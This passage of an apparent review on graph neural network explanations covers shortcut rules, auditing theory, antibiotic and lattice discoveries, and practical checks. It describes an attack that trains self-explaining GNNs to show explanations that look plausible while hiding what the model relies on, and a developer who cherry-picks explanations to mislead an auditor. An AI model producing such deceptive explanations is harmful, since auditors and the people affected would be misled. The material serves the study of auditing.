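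GESN's explanations matched the motifs noticeably less well than the others' on three datasets. This was because a second rule, based on the average number of neighbours per node, also solves those datasets. In BA2Motif, for example, one class contains a five-node ring and the other a "house", which is the same ring with one extra edge. The average is 2 in every graph of the first class and 2.08 in every graph of the second, so a model can classify these graphs without recognising either shape.

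Fontanesi and colleagues then rescored the explanations by how well they picked out nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. The table shows the results for CAM, an explainer that splits the network's output into a contribution from each node. A score of 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

| Dataset | Match with motif: GESN, GIN, GC | Match with well-connected nodes: GESN, GIN, GC |
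|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 80.6, 95.4, 100 | 100, 82.2, 73.1 |
| BA2Motif | 76.9, 91.1, 84.3 | 100, 81.2, 96.5 |
| GridHouse | 69.6, 90.3, 95.3 | 100, 84.7, 90.0 |

GESN fits the second rule perfectly on all three datasets. The convolutional networks mostly fit the motif better, although GC on BA2Motif does not.

The choice of explainer also affects the diagnosis. For GIN on BA2grid, CAM favours the motif, but Integrated Gradients, which scores inputs by their influence on the output, gives 86.3 for the motif and 100 for the well-connected nodes. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the uninformative node features in these datasets, which let the nodes with the most neighbours influence the output most. GNNExplainer often did little better than random scores, and they left it out of the second comparison.

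Changing the graphs would give stronger evidence than either explainer. Adding one edge to the random part of a BA2Motif graph that contains the plain ring raises the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house. This should change the predicted label if the network relies on average degree, but not if it relies on the house.

The result also affects how researchers evaluate explanations. A low score against the annotated motif may mean that the explainer is bad, or that it has correctly shown that the network uses a different rule. A follow-up study, *Analyzing Explanations of Deep Graph Networks Through Node Centrality and Connectivity* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), found that convolutional networks tend to recognise higher-order structures and recursive networks lower-order ones. *Bridging XAI and spectral analysis to investigate the inductive biases* (Fontanesi, Micheli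 and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to real chemical benchmarks, where the networks' preferences lay on a continuum instead of falling into two types.

### Auditing a model from its explanations

An outside auditor has a harder task than a developer, because the company that supplies the explanations may want to hide something. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining GNNs to highlight whatever an attacker chose, by adding a loss that pushes the chosen nodes' scores to 1 and all others to 0. On the Mutagenicity dataset, this lowered GSAT's accuracy only from 80.6% to 79.6%. The attack can also produce explanations that look right to people but omit attributes the model relies on, so an auditor can't approve a model just because its explanations match expert opinion.

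Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many decisions and explanations an auditor would need to see to check the explanations without access to the model. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions within that region. For example, a company might tell a rejected job applicant that it rejects everyone with less than two years' experience and no degree. This explanation is wrong to the extent that the model accepts applicants who fit that description.

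The auditor chooses an error threshold γ and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose error is at least γ. To check one explanation, the auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the same region. The difficulty therefore depends on the locality λ, the probability that a random person falls in the smallest region the company uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which it fails at least a third of the time unless it sees roughly

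n ≈ 1/λ

cases, ignoring constants and a small correction to the exponent. If the smallest region covers one person in a million, the auditor may need about a million cases. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ. It divides the cases into two sets and uses the decisions in one to check the explanations in the other.

When data has many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one example, points lie on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion.

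The theorem requires at least one continuous feature, so it does not cover molecules described only by their elements and bonds. If an auditor reads a highlighted subgraph as a claim about every graph that contains it, there may be no other graphs to check the claim against. Many molecules contain an O–H group, but very few contain a particular fragment of 19 atoms.

For discrete data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point to an earlier test by Dasgupta and colleagues, which checks whether inputs with identical explanations get identical predictions. The test would catch a model that highlights the same atom for both labels, but not the green-and-violet code in RBGV, because that code always pairs each node with the same label.

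Even accurate explanations may tell the recipient little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows, for a wide range of methods, that an explanation is informative only if the recipient already knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that an income €2,000 higher would have led to approval. By itself, this reveals only the model's decision for one other possible applicant. If the applicant also knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, they can infer something about its decisions at similar incomes. Similarly, a highlighted O–H group would reveal a great deal about a self-explaining GNN if the recipient knew that the model tests for a single motif.

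Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Access to the code helps but is not always enough. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which Bob supplies explanations of the form "a different value here would have changed the decision" and secretly avoids any that mention sex, relationship or marital status. Alice, the auditor, has his code and his stated criterion for choosing explanations. When the criterion is precise enough, she can recompute the best explanations and see that Bob's are worse. Under a different criterion, the ten explanations she examines fit what he stated, so she can't tell whether he avoided those features.

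*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies the value of deeper access to a model. It trains a separate network to carry out audits, varying how many of the model's hidden layers the network can access, how many queries it can make and how large it is. One of the network's tasks is to detect whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

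### Substructures that led to an antibiotic class

The best-known discovery made with GNN explanations is a class of antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues looked for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that has become resistant to many drugs. According to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, they tested 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells. They trained ensembles of GNNs on the results and used them to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

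The explanations came from a separate algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, so these were not self-explaining GNNs. According to MDedge, the search chose atoms and bonds to remove from a molecule, and the researchers gave the remaining substructures to the model to see which were likely responsible for the activity. They called the resulting substructures "rationales" and grouped compounds that shared one into possible structural classes.

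Such a rationale resembles a minimal explanation because it is a part of the molecule for which the model still predicts activity. It shares the weaknesses of minimal explanations and of post-hoc explainers that test a model on fragments. Wong told MDedge that the method identifies the substructure that causes high activity, not one merely correlated with it. The search can support this claim only for the model's prediction, because removing atoms on a computer does not show what they do to a bacterium.

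Laboratory tests make this case stronger than most. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that active compounds were enriched in the structural classes derived from rationales. One class works against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and bacteria did not develop substantial resistance to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin and thigh.

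The mouse experiments show that the compounds work, which would be true even if the explanations were wrong. The enrichment is evidence about the explanations because it connects activity to the highlighted substructures, but it doesn't show that each highlighted atom is necessary. Chemists would have to compare compounds that differ only in part of the substructure to show that.

Chemistry suits subgraph explanations unusually well. Activity often depends on whether a molecule contains a particular group, and for such motif tasks a minimal explanation is also sufficient. Chemists can also easily act on a substructure by searching a catalogue for other compounds that contain it and ordering them. In the search for antibiotics, finding one good class of compounds was enough, so there was no need to find every cause of activity.

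Low toxicity is harder to explain with substructures, because it may depend on the absence of harmful groups, which no substructure can show. Wong and colleagues predicted toxicity separately. If activity had depended on molecular size, as the AIDS labels appear to, the rationales would have been much less useful as starting points for new drugs.

### Conjectures, particles and patients

Mathematics offers a stricter test than the laboratory because someone may be able to prove or refute the hypothesis. In *Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures*, Giannini, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) trained GNNs with a built-in readable layer on lattices. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, written ∨, and a greatest lower bound, written ∧. It can be drawn as a graph, with its elements as nodes and the order as edges.

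One property of interest is whether a lattice is distributive, meaning that

x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z)

for all its elements. The smallest lattices that fail have five elements. In the one called N₅, the elements a and b lie between a bottom 0 and a top 1, with a below b, while c also lies between 0 and 1 but is not comparable with a or b. Then b ∧ (a ∨ c) = b ∧ 1 = b, but (b ∧ a) ∨ (b ∧ c) = a ∨ 0 = a. A classical theorem states that a lattice is distributive exactly when it contains neither N₅ nor a second five-element lattice, M₃.

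This makes "not distributive" a motif-like label, and a highlighted copy of N₅ fully justifies it. A distributive lattice has no such part to highlight, just as methane has no O–H group. The match with chemical motifs is imperfect because, if edges join only elements that are adjacent in the order, other elements may lie between a and b, and then the five elements of N₅ do not form a ring of five nodes.

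Giannini and colleagues report that their networks' explanations agreed with known results and that some highlighted subgraphs suggested new conjectures. Agreement with a known theorem is a good test of the method because the theorem is independent of the model. A new conjecture has not passed such a test. Mathematicians can look for counterexamples among lattices the model never saw. A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, but only a proof can establish it.

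LRI's designers tested it on simulated particle collisions, where the simulation records which detector signals come from the decay of interest. Matching this record shows that the model can find a known pattern, which is useful for checking a detector's data but isn't yet a discovery. Azzolin and colleagues mention power grid analysis and health forecasting as intended high-risk uses for self-explaining GNNs.

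Explanations are easier to test for power grids than for patients. If a model predicts that a failure will spread through a grid and highlights three lines, an engineer can disconnect or reinforce those lines in a simulation. But when a model highlights two earlier diagnoses to explain why it predicts a patient will become ill, nobody can remove those diagnoses and see what happens. A doctor's agreement would show only that the explanation is plausible, and the attack on GSAT shows that plausible explanations can hide what a model uses.

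### Checks before relying on an explanation

The easiest check is to compare the model with a baseline that uses only whole-graph statistics, such as the number of nodes, the number of edges, their ratio and the count of each element. This would have exposed the size rule in AIDS and the rule based on the average number of neighbours in BA2Motif. If the baseline does as well as the GNN, the GNN may still have learned a motif, so the next step is to find or construct graphs for which the motif and the statistics predict different classes, like the BA2Motif graph with an added edge.

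Another check keeps the explanation and restores different parts of the rest of the graph, as EST does. Suppose a model follows the size rule and highlights five atoms in a molecule of 20. If the test restores each of the other 15 atoms with probability one half, half of the resulting graphs have at most 12 atoms and their label changes, so the explanation correctly fails. But if the model highlights one atom in a molecule of ten, no restored graph can have more than 12 atoms, so the explanation always passes. To detect the problem, the tester has to place the highlighted atom in larger molecules.

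Retraining with different random seeds shows which parts of an explanation are accidental, and retraining with a different architecture can reveal a second rule, as GESN did. A developer who suspects a shortcut can also remove it from the data and retrain. This is hard with the AIDS dataset because the size rule is right for more than 99% of the molecules. Giving both classes the same mix of sizes would leave very few molecules, so the developer would need new data.

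A hypothesis about the world has to be tested without the model. If a laboratory tests only compounds that the model rates highly and that contain the highlighted group, a high success rate supports the model's predictions but reveals little about the group. The laboratory should also test highly rated compounds without the group and, where chemists can make them, close variants in which only the group has changed.
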